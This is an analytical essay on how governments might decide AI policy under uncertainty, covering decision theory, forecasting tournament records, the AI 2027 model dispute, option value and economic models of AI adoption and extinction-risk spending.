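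This defence works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. Robust decision-making often defines it as low regret, which depends on the other options being compared. That is why including a total shutdown in the invented example changed the choice between Build and Brake, even though nobody would have chosen the shutdown. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, particularly for catastrophes. If scientists discovered that the Earth was about to become uninhabitable and that nothing could have prevented it, everybody's regret would be zero, but it would still be a catastrophe.

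With a fixed standard, the choice of plan may depend on exactly where somebody sets it. In the invented example, a standard of 45 points favours Brake, the only plan that never scores less, but a standard of 70 favours Build, which passes in two futures, while Wait passes in one and Brake in none. The rule also treats a plan that misses the standard by one point in some future as no better there than one that ends in disaster, whereas expected value would take the difference into account.

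Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict. They note that even if accepting every good-enough plan is better than counting first places, some other way of voting might be better than both. Evidence from practice can't settle the question yet either, because people have used these tools to plan for the distant future, and nobody has seen how those plans turn out.

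## How far probabilities about AI can be trusted

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that thin evidence may support only a range of probabilities, which conflicts with a famous argument in decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage argued that anyone whose choices are consistent already has exact probabilities, even if they never state them. On this view, a government only has to worry about whether its probabilities are accurate. It may be reasonable for the government to have only a range if Savage is wrong.

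### Savage's theorem and Ellsberg's urn

Savage wanted to infer people's probabilities from their choices. Suppose a minister must choose between a bet that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035 and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If only one ball is red, she will probably bet on AGI, and if 99 are red, she will bet on the urn. If she switches at 30 red balls, her probability for AGI by 2035 is 30%.

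Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, she chooses as if she were maximising expected value, using a single set of probabilities and a single scale of values. The rules require that she can compare any two options, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Another rule, the "sure-thing principle", is that if two options give the same result in some future, that result should not affect her choice between them. For example, a cabinet comparing two AI laws that would do equally well under slow progress should ignore the slow future when choosing between them.

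In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, described choices that break this principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. No set of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring A to B implies that black is less likely than red, but preferring D to C implies the opposite, since C and D both pay on yellow. People who choose this way seem to prefer known odds. They know that A wins with probability one third and D with probability two thirds, but they know only a range for B and C.

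Savage's defenders regard this as a mistake that people should correct once somebody explains it. Ellsberg found that some careful people kept their choices after thinking about the rules, and reported that Savage was among them. This makes the choices hard to dismiss as confusion, though it doesn't prove they are rational.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out a rule in 1989 that allows such choices. The planner keeps a whole set of probabilities, calculates each plan's expected value under every member of the set, and scores the plan by the lowest result:

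score = lowest expected value across the set of probabilities

The rule picks the plan whose lowest expected value is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to two thirds. The lowest expected values are about $33 for A, $0 for B, $33 for C and $67 for D, so the rule picks A over B and D over C.

The invented government's three advisers put the chance of the fast future at 5%, 15% and 50%, and all put the chance of the steady one at 30%. Across their estimates, the lowest expected value is 38 for Wait, 59.5 for Build and 50.5 for Brake. The government would choose Build, which has the highest of these, whereas under maximin without any probabilities it would choose Brake. Even a very wide range of probabilities can therefore make a cautious government's choice less extreme.

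The rule's drawback is that one adviser can decide the outcome. If most advisers put the chance between 5% and 8% and one puts it at 12%, the rule selects Build, although Wait is slightly better by everyone else's estimates. The government therefore has to decide whose estimates to include. In Ellsberg's urn, the known ball counts fix the limits on the probabilities. For AI, the best substitute for those counts is the record of people who have made forecasts about it.

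### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants worked alone, then with people from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments.

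The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI specialists' was 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Months of argument barely narrowed these gaps, even though participants had a financial reason to persuade one another. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, later wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. If he is right, the tournament is weak evidence about what well-informed people would conclude after a good discussion.

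The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a better use of their time than more general argument, but most of the questions have not yet resolved.

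The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the results that AI later achieved. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
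| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI, the superforecasters by more. How much less a planner should trust the superforecasters depends on whether their four misses were independent or had a shared cause. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios in the table would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists. But anyone who underestimated how much AI would improve as models got larger would have missed on all four. If the results are counted as a single miss, using the average probabilities of 24.6% for the specialists and 9.7% for the superforecasters, the odds in favour of the specialists are only about 2.5 to 1.

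Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. They didn't underestimate technology in general, since both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it was. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than the trend formula. A government could therefore reasonably start with the trend and ask its forecasters to justify any departure from it.

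The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to believe. It found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. This may be partly because participants differed little in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with extinction. Whatever the reason, superforecasters' records give little reason to prefer their estimate of 0.38% to the estimate of 3%.

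### The expert panel since 2025

More recently, between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

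This apparent five-year error rests on a test of only 15 problems, as a reader of the post pointed out. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is four more than any one of them but only two more than all four combined.

The panel made a similar error in spring 2026. The institute asked it to forecast the longest time horizon an AI model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that more than seven months of the year remained.

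The longer-range forecasts from the same survey are harder to defend. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at the same success rate by 2030. Together, the two medians imply that the horizon would double about every seven months until the end of 2026 and then only about once every three years. Progress could slow like that if money, chips or research ideas ran short, but a planner who relies on the 2030 date is assuming a sharp slowdown.

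*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls AI a forecasting anomaly and gives two possible explanations. The first is that forecasters may have made one large, unlucky mistake between 2022 and 2026 that looks like many, because AI's various abilities tend to improve together. The second is that their usual method of adjusting a base rate slightly may suit AI badly, and they might have done better to rely on the general idea that larger models trained on more data keep getting better. The first explanation is becoming harder to accept, because the panel's forecasters in 2025 and 2026 knew how far AI had already come and still underestimated its next steps.

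*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains, however, that questions with distant deadlines can distort a forecaster's apparent calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a 30% chance of happening by 2040, and exactly 30 of them will happen. By the end of 2027, five might have happened, but none can have failed, because the deadline is still years away. Anybody who scores only the settled questions will find that events given a 30% chance happened every time, and will wrongly conclude that the forecaster's probabilities were far too low. In data from Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 events had deadlines after the researchers collected the data, but including them visibly changed the calibration curve.

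The Olympiad forecast has this problem, since the question would still be open if no AI had reached gold level. The benchmark forecasts from 2022 mostly avoid it because they had fixed dates. In the panel's forecasts for 2026, record scores can only rise during the year, so forecasts that were too low can be shown to be wrong early, while those that were too high can be shown to be wrong only after December. The evidence that experts underestimate AI is therefore good, but it probably looks somewhat stronger than it is.

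For some scenarios, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. According to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a major flaw in the institute's report is that it treated this predicted share as a probability. A member who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and one who is 99% sure would both answer 30%. The criticism doesn't affect the panel's AGI forecast, because the institute asked for a probability there.

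A planner should also consider how much experts disagree, not just how uncertain the median expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

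### Forecasts that expected too much

Errors in the other direction are just as easy to find, especially over longer periods. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI's arrival that found experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. Forecasters often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked.

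The Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" shows the same pattern over a shorter period. In March 2023 the site's forecasters expected it within two or three years. By July 2026 they expected it in August 2028, still two years away. The question's criteria may partly explain the delay. One system has to pass a demanding conversation test, do well on a mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things, and few companies have a reason to enter a system for that combination. Sarma and colleagues expect precise criteria to lead to earlier forecasts, because such criteria describe an easier target than AGI in general, but here they may have made the forecast later.

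*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research during 2027. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. If that pace had continued, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would have happened around the middle of 2029. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated AI progress in the same year that the expert panel underestimated it. A planner who averaged the two forecasts might have done better than one who relied on either alone, though one year is too short to establish a rule.

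Kokotajlo has changed his own dates several times.

| When | His forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with even odds by about 2028 | Fast growth in the length of tasks AI could do, and the help AI would give to AI research |
| Late 2025 | AGI around 2030 | Events ran slower than the scenario, and a new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding |
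| April 2026 | Automated software engineering by mid-2028, instead of late 2029 | Three months of faster progress |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely during 2027 | METR's report on the pace of development at Anthropic |

The table's dates are for different milestones, so they do not show a single forecast moving back and forth. Still, his expectations moved about three years later and then most of the way back in roughly 19 months. Sarma and colleagues see the move to 2030 as a healthy response to evidence. They add that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice, because both are much earlier than the dates most forecasters gave five years before.

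A good forecaster may change her mind often. But if she has used all her evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because she would already have made any change that could be predicted. Kokotajlo's revisions have gone both ways. The median date in the AI Impacts surveys has mostly moved earlier, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. That suggests that the earlier respondents were slow to respond to evidence, which supports a date somewhat earlier than the latest median, though we can't tell from the trend how much earlier.

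### The dispute over *AI 2027*'s model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the best-known criticism of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. The model estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, partly by extending the trend in time horizons. In one version, which received a large share of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the total time is

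d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

so the horizon becomes infinite after 10d months. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that is 45 months, wherever the horizon starts.

Under the accelerating curve, the starting point makes oddly little difference. Suppose AI becomes a superhuman coder at a horizon of 1,000 hours. It gets there in about 29 months if it starts from a horizon of one hour, and in about 40 months if it starts from one second. An AI system whose horizon is 3,600 times shorter is therefore less than a year behind. If every doubling took 4.5 months instead, the difference would be more than four years. Titotal argued that the authors had too little evidence for the accelerating curve, that it fitted past data poorly, and that readers had mistaken a rough model for rigorous research.

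Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, replied for the group. He accepted several corrections but defended the idea of acceleration. He argued that a person who can do a two-week project needs few new skills to do a four-week one, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. He also argued that an AI system that can do everything people can do has no longest task, so its horizon must become unlimited at some point. Lifland added that carrying on as though nothing will happen is also a bet, and that the group's forecasts drew on judgement as well as the model.

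The reply gives a good reason to take acceleration seriously but not to assume any particular rate, and the date depends heavily on the rate. An outsider could find the problem because the group had published its assumptions. Sarma and colleagues complain that such checking is rare. Other influential models start from estimates of the human brain's computing power, which differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the models' results.

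### From one-year questions to a one-time event

According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million settled forecasting questions on four platforms found that events happened about as often as forecasters had said they would. It also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, warns that combining results from different subjects can hide large differences in calibration. A platform that is well calibrated on elections and sport may therefore be badly calibrated on AI.

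Even a perfect record on next year's AI questions would be weak evidence about AGI if people with very different AGI dates expect much the same next year. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%. The first gives an 80% chance that the time horizon will double next year, and the second gives 70%. If it does double, the odds shift toward the first forecaster by a factor of only 8/7. Starting from even odds, the first forecaster would need about 17 independent successes of this kind to become ten times as credible as the second, and AI questions are seldom independent. Even AGI arriving by 2030 would shift the odds by a factor of only 5.

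A little evidence exists on forecasts over decades. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. These results are encouraging for slow-moving subjects with a long history, but AGI has no such history, and its forecasters expect fast change.

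AI systems that make forecasts have this problem too. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when someone asks an AI system to assume the views of people who expect AGI soon, it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what those views imply.

Scoblic and Tetlock's question clusters can still narrow the range if they include questions on which the rival views differ, such as the amount of research that companies will hand to AI next year.

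### RAND's ranking of signals

Sarma and colleagues rank the common signals about AGI by how consistent and independent the evidence for each one is.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more ability |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors may be caught in a bubble |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and the participants may be biased |
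| Performance continuing to improve with scale | Medium | The pattern may fail with new methods or tests |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how quickly AI will spread |

A signal can have a high rating without predicting AGI well. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and a forecast that it will grow next year is probably right, but that is a forecast about data centres. Highly rated signals are easier to trust partly because they are further from what a government wants to know, which is whether and when AI will become dangerous.

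The high rating for dates moving earlier seems generous. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction, which would be strong evidence if they were independent. But the forecasters share many of the same sources and contacts. Investment has a similar weakness, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, because the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest forecasts, and each may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind. (Forecasts can also change the events they describe, which makes all of these signals harder to interpret.)

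### When a range is enough

The forecasting record doesn't justify choosing one probability or one date for AGI, but it does rule out some extremes. AI has repeatedly advanced faster than forecasters expected, so it is unreasonable to give AGI no chance before 2035. The long history of failed predictions also rules out being certain of 2027. The remaining range is still very wide, and whether that matters depends on the decision being made.

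Knowing the exact probability matters less when a moderate plan is available. In the invented example, Build is the best plan when the chance of the fast future is between about 11% and 58%, and it still does fairly well outside that range. With the steady future at 30%, a government that had chosen Build would gain at most 6.5 points by learning the exact probability and switching to the best plan. Without Build, the government would have to choose between Wait and Brake, and Brake would become the better plan once the chance of the fast future rose above about 35%. Brake would score 32.5 points less than Wait if that chance was 5%, and Wait would score 17 points less than Brake if it was 50%. Such a government would need a much better forecast than anybody can now supply. It might do better to spend money creating a moderate option than on further forecasting.

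Large spending decisions depend more on the probability. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and a country of 50 million people values preventing a death at $10 million. Counting only people alive now, the programme is worth $190 billion to the country at the superforecasters' 0.38% and $1.5 trillion at the specialists' 3%. If it costs $50 billion, the country should pay for it on either estimate, and even on the later sceptical group's 0.12%. If it involves restricting AI at a cost of $1 trillion, it is worth the money only on the specialists' estimate. The calculation also assumes that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, and there is even less evidence for that than for the size of the risk.

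Dates matter in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues are right that a government should begin preparing whether it expects AGI in 2027 or 2030, but they are less convincing when they say the difference has little practical importance. A testing agency that takes two years to set up would be ready by 2030 but not by 2027, when the government would have to rely on emergency powers and borrowed staff. A government with enough money can prepare both the agency and the emergency measures. One that has to choose needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before the agency could open, but not whether it would otherwise arrive in 2035 or 2050. Retraining programmes for workers can wait for more evidence, since Sarma and colleagues expect that governments can respond to job losses as they appear.

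## Whether too little preparation costs more than too much

A government can wait for job losses to appear only if it can respond once they do. Sarma and colleagues add that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that follow workers from job to job take years of legislation and administration. Starting early might waste some money, but starting late might leave many people without help. People often make the same comparison to argue that governments should prepare for advanced AI to arrive soon, even if they doubt that it will.

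### The argument from unequal costs

Sarma and colleagues make the argument by comparing two mistakes. In the first, AI that transforms the economy arrives in the early 2030s and the government has done little to prepare. Companies might then release dangerous systems without safeguards, regulation might become chaotic, and the country might fall behind rivals with more coherent plans. In the second, the government prepares during the 2020s but such AI doesn't arrive until 2050. The government has paid too early for technical staff, evaluators and monitoring, but these are useful anyway.

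Suppose a measure costs C if it turns out to be unnecessary and prevents a net loss of L if it is needed, and the chance that it is needed is p. It is worth taking when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the measure is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. If L is 99 times C, the threshold falls to 1%. A planner can therefore justify acting on a low probability when L is much larger than C.

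Too much preparation can also be worse than too little. In the invented example, with the steady future left out, moving from Wait to Build loses 15 points if AI is slow and gains 40 if it is fast and dangerous, so it is worthwhile when the chance of the fast future is above 27%. Moving from Build to Brake loses another 35 points if AI is slow but gains only 20 more if it is fast, so the chance would have to be above 64%. The danger is the same in both cases but the thresholds differ, so anyone who argues that too little preparation is worse has to make the case separately for each measure.

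### Costs that are hard to see

Critics say the argument leaves out some of the harms of preparation. In Sarma and colleagues' summary of their case, money and staff devoted to a speculative danger can't be used for present problems or for useful applications of AI. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than startups can. Barriers to open-source development may leave power with a few leading laboratories, and badly designed restrictions may stop people from using today's AI for defence. Researchers may also abandon projects that would have succeeded, and nobody can count the inventions lost this way.

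The costs of early rules are spread over many people and often arrive late, whereas a disaster is vivid and people can blame somebody for it. Officials may therefore give those costs too little weight. But they may also neglect preparation, because voters seldom notice a disaster that didn't happen.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the hidden losses. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Some of the missing devices might have been dangerous, and a patent doesn't always lead to a useful product, but the fall is large for a legal change that was only a possibility.

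Critics also object that the argument can justify almost any spending. Sarma and colleagues respond by recommending measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hardest disputes, which are about measures that are very costly if AI develops slowly or turns out to be safe.

### Four kinds of preparation

Some invented figures show how much the measures differ. Suppose an AI disaster would kill 1% of a country of 50 million people, and the country values preventing each death at $10 million. The loss would be $5 trillion. If an agency that tests AI systems cost $300 million a year, or $3 billion over ten years, it would pay for itself by reducing the chance of the disaster by 0.06 percentage points. A halt to AI development that cost $500 billion would have to reduce that chance by 10 percentage points.

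The argument is strong for expertise and measurement. Sarma and colleagues think both would keep their value even if developers switched to a completely different kind of AI, because skilled evaluators can learn to test new systems. Both need continuing funds, since leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, but running the agency from 2026 to 2050 would cost only $7.2 billion.

Standby legal powers also take little effort to draft, and a legislature may be unable to pass a good law in the middle of a crisis. The main risk is that a government abuses them or uses them on a false alarm. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, powers to contain computing hardware, models, deployed systems and infrastructure were the only capabilities required in existential scenarios but not in less severe ones. That result is based on few ratings, but it suggests treating such powers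 as insurance against the very worst cases, with clear triggers and expiry dates to limit misuse. With those limits, the argument for preparing is fairly strong here too.

Restricting deployment means losing some of AI's benefits from the first day, whether or not the danger is real. Sarma and colleagues class strict near-term safety requirements among the policies that make sense only if AGI is coming soon. A narrow restriction may still be justified. For example, keeping AI agents out of power station control rooms gives up little and could prevent a great deal of harm, while requiring a licence for every new model would affect thousands of harmless products.

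Supporters and opponents of a halt to AI development can each claim that the other side's policy would do far more harm if it proved mistaken. Supporters fear extinction, while opponents fear a hostile state's permanent lead or the loss of new medicines. The principle that too little preparation is worse than too much doesn't help decide between them, because people disagree about which policy would leave the country less safe.

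### Preparing for the wrong event

A country can also pay for preparation and still be unprepared. The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, focused on coping with a disease that would spread anyway, so officials had thought too little about how to stop one. The government had also stockpiled influenza drugs that were no use against a coronavirus.

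Some of the work did carry over. Officials used an emergency bill they had drafted for an influenza pandemic as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Unlike the drugs, the powers in the bill were useful against more than one disease. Similarly, a team able to investigate any serious AI incident could be more useful to a government than a detailed plan for one kind of model theft.

The argument from unequal costs is weaker if we might prepare for the wrong event. Suppose Build has an even chance of suiting the danger that arrives, and otherwise does no better than Wait. Its average saving in the fast future then falls from 40 points to 20. Leaving the steady future aside again, Build is better than Wait only if the chance of the fast future is above 43%, up from 27%.

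Official planning can also miss dangers because its scope is narrow. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, so an official could follow that rule correctly and leave out a danger that would take five years to prepare for.

### The evidence dilemma

The UK might have planned better if it had known more about the next pandemic, but waiting to learn more is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work and are hard to remove, but those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

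David Collingridge described an older version in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where early choices based on military needs steered the industry away from reactor designs that might have been safer and more efficient.

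Collingridge's version explains why delay can be a mistake even when the early harm is small. A hospital could safely wait for evidence of harm if it could replace its AI system in an afternoon, but not if it has dismissed the staff who knew how to work without the system. Rules can also become hard to change, since companies that have paid for a licence may lobby to keep the licensing system. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. That advice applies to the technology and the law, and it doesn't always favour caution.

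### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to projects that destroy a natural area. A government can put off damming a valley and still build the dam next year, but it can't restore the valley once the dam is built. A small expected gain is therefore not enough to justify building, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

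Suppose hospitals can adopt an AI system that does 10 points of good a year if it is safe and 30 points of net harm a year if it isn't. It has a 20% chance of being unsafe, so a year's use has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points. The table gives the expected total over two years. In the first column of results, a year of laboratory study reveals whether the system is safe. In the second, only a year of hospital use does.

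| Choice | Study reveals harm | Only use reveals harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, and can stop later | 10 | 10 |
| Adopt now, and can't stop | 4 | 4 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 8 | 2 |

If hospitals can't stop using the system once they start, and studying it first would reveal the harm, waiting doubles the expected result from 4 points to 8. If the harm shows up only in use, hospitals learn nothing by waiting, and adopting now is better even if they can't stop later. If hospitals can stop at any time, they should also start now.

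News Ghana reports that in April 2026 Bo Li of the International Monetary Fund recommended policies with high option value and advised governments not to base their plans on one view of how fast AI will spread. The option value of slower adoption depends on how people would learn about the harm.

### How fast to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however many industries have switched.

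In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would arrive after 20 years on average. The damage is between one and five times an industry's output, and half the industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. By Bayes's rule, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the chance that one is coming from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years would reduce it to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

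There are two reasons for the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future worth more, so a short delay matters less by comparison. The journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), states more cautiously that the result holds if the damages are large.

The model also supports narrower restrictions. Companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. If a government can't set a separate tax for each industry, it can still do better than leaving companies alone. It can keep the technology out of the industries where it could do most harm until the risk has fallen, and let the others choose freely. The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve less weight, since Acemoglu and Lensman admit that nobody knows the values of the quantities behind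 them.

Gans questions their assumption about learning. A year without a disaster is reassuring if millions of people have used an AI system, but much less so if almost nobody has. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If adoption is reversible, a government should speed it up to find problems sooner. In the hospital example, using the system for one year is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Over two years, hospitals that can stop should try the system if the chance of harm is below 40%, because the first year shows them whether to continue.

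Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, someone who expects AI to do more good than harm should slow down, while a moderate pessimist may want some early adoption to learn from it. Under his assumption about how harm is discovered, the best choice in the hospital example is to start in two-thirds of hospitals, which gives about 4.7 points, compared with 4 for all of them and 2 for none. But if careful monitoring made a trial in a tenth of hospitals certain to reveal any harm, the result would be 7.6 points. Good measurement can therefore provide much of the information that would otherwise require wide adoption, which is another reason to fund it early.

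Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs but may miss harms that arise when people change their behaviour. A test might show that an AI tutor gives correct answers but miss that pupils who use it lose the will to study. On this reasoning, a government might let schools try AI tutors early, as long as the schools can stop using them, and require tests before a company publishes the weights of a model that could help attackers. His model is a poor guide to the risk of losing control of AI altogether, because people might not survive to use what they had learned.

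### Growth against extinction

Models of adoption deal mainly with damage that a country could survive. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In the most detailed version, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. He calculates the highest chance of extinction at which using AI is still better than never using it.

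The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so consumption can provide only a limited amount of wellbeing. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction. Where the death rate halves, people live for 200 years on average instead of 100.

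| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halves | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Someone who accepts the 10% chance of catastrophe from the AI Impacts survey, and treats it as a chance of extinction, can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether AI also extends lives. With γ at 2, AI isn't worth the risk if it only makes people richer, however much richer, but it is worth the risk if it also halves the death rate. Longer lives count for so much because they directly offset the risk of death, whereas a second car adds little to the life of someone who already has one.

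These results do not show that society should accept a 29% risk. Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer, though he says delay may be the best choice. If the only loss from delay is the lives that a halved death rate would save, his figures imply that a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than the table shows.

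Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), helps answer the objection that fear of disaster can justify any spending. Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His main case has a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight.

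Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of them the right amount is zero. Approximately, spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake > 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. The value of the lives at stake is the expected loss from the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the left side would be about 0.6, and the country should spend nothing. The argument therefore doesn't justify safety programmes that barely reduce the danger, even if the danger is large.

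Stanford's business school reported in January 2026 that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk from AI (Stanford GSB, 2026). He is surely right that a 1% risk to everyone's life would justify a lot of spending if the spending reduced that risk. But nobody has measured how effective it would be, and Jones chose the range of effectiveness in his simulations himself. Safety researchers might also struggle to use $310 billion well in the first year, because there are few of them.

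### Estimates that would settle the question

Better estimates would probably do little to change the case for early spending on expertise and measurement. Even if that spending cost twice as much as expected, the testing agency in the invented example would need to reduce the chance of disaster by only 0.12 percentage points to be worth funding. For standby powers, it would help to know how long a government would take to pass a workable law in a crisis and how often it would misuse one that already existed. Past emergencies offer some evidence on both.

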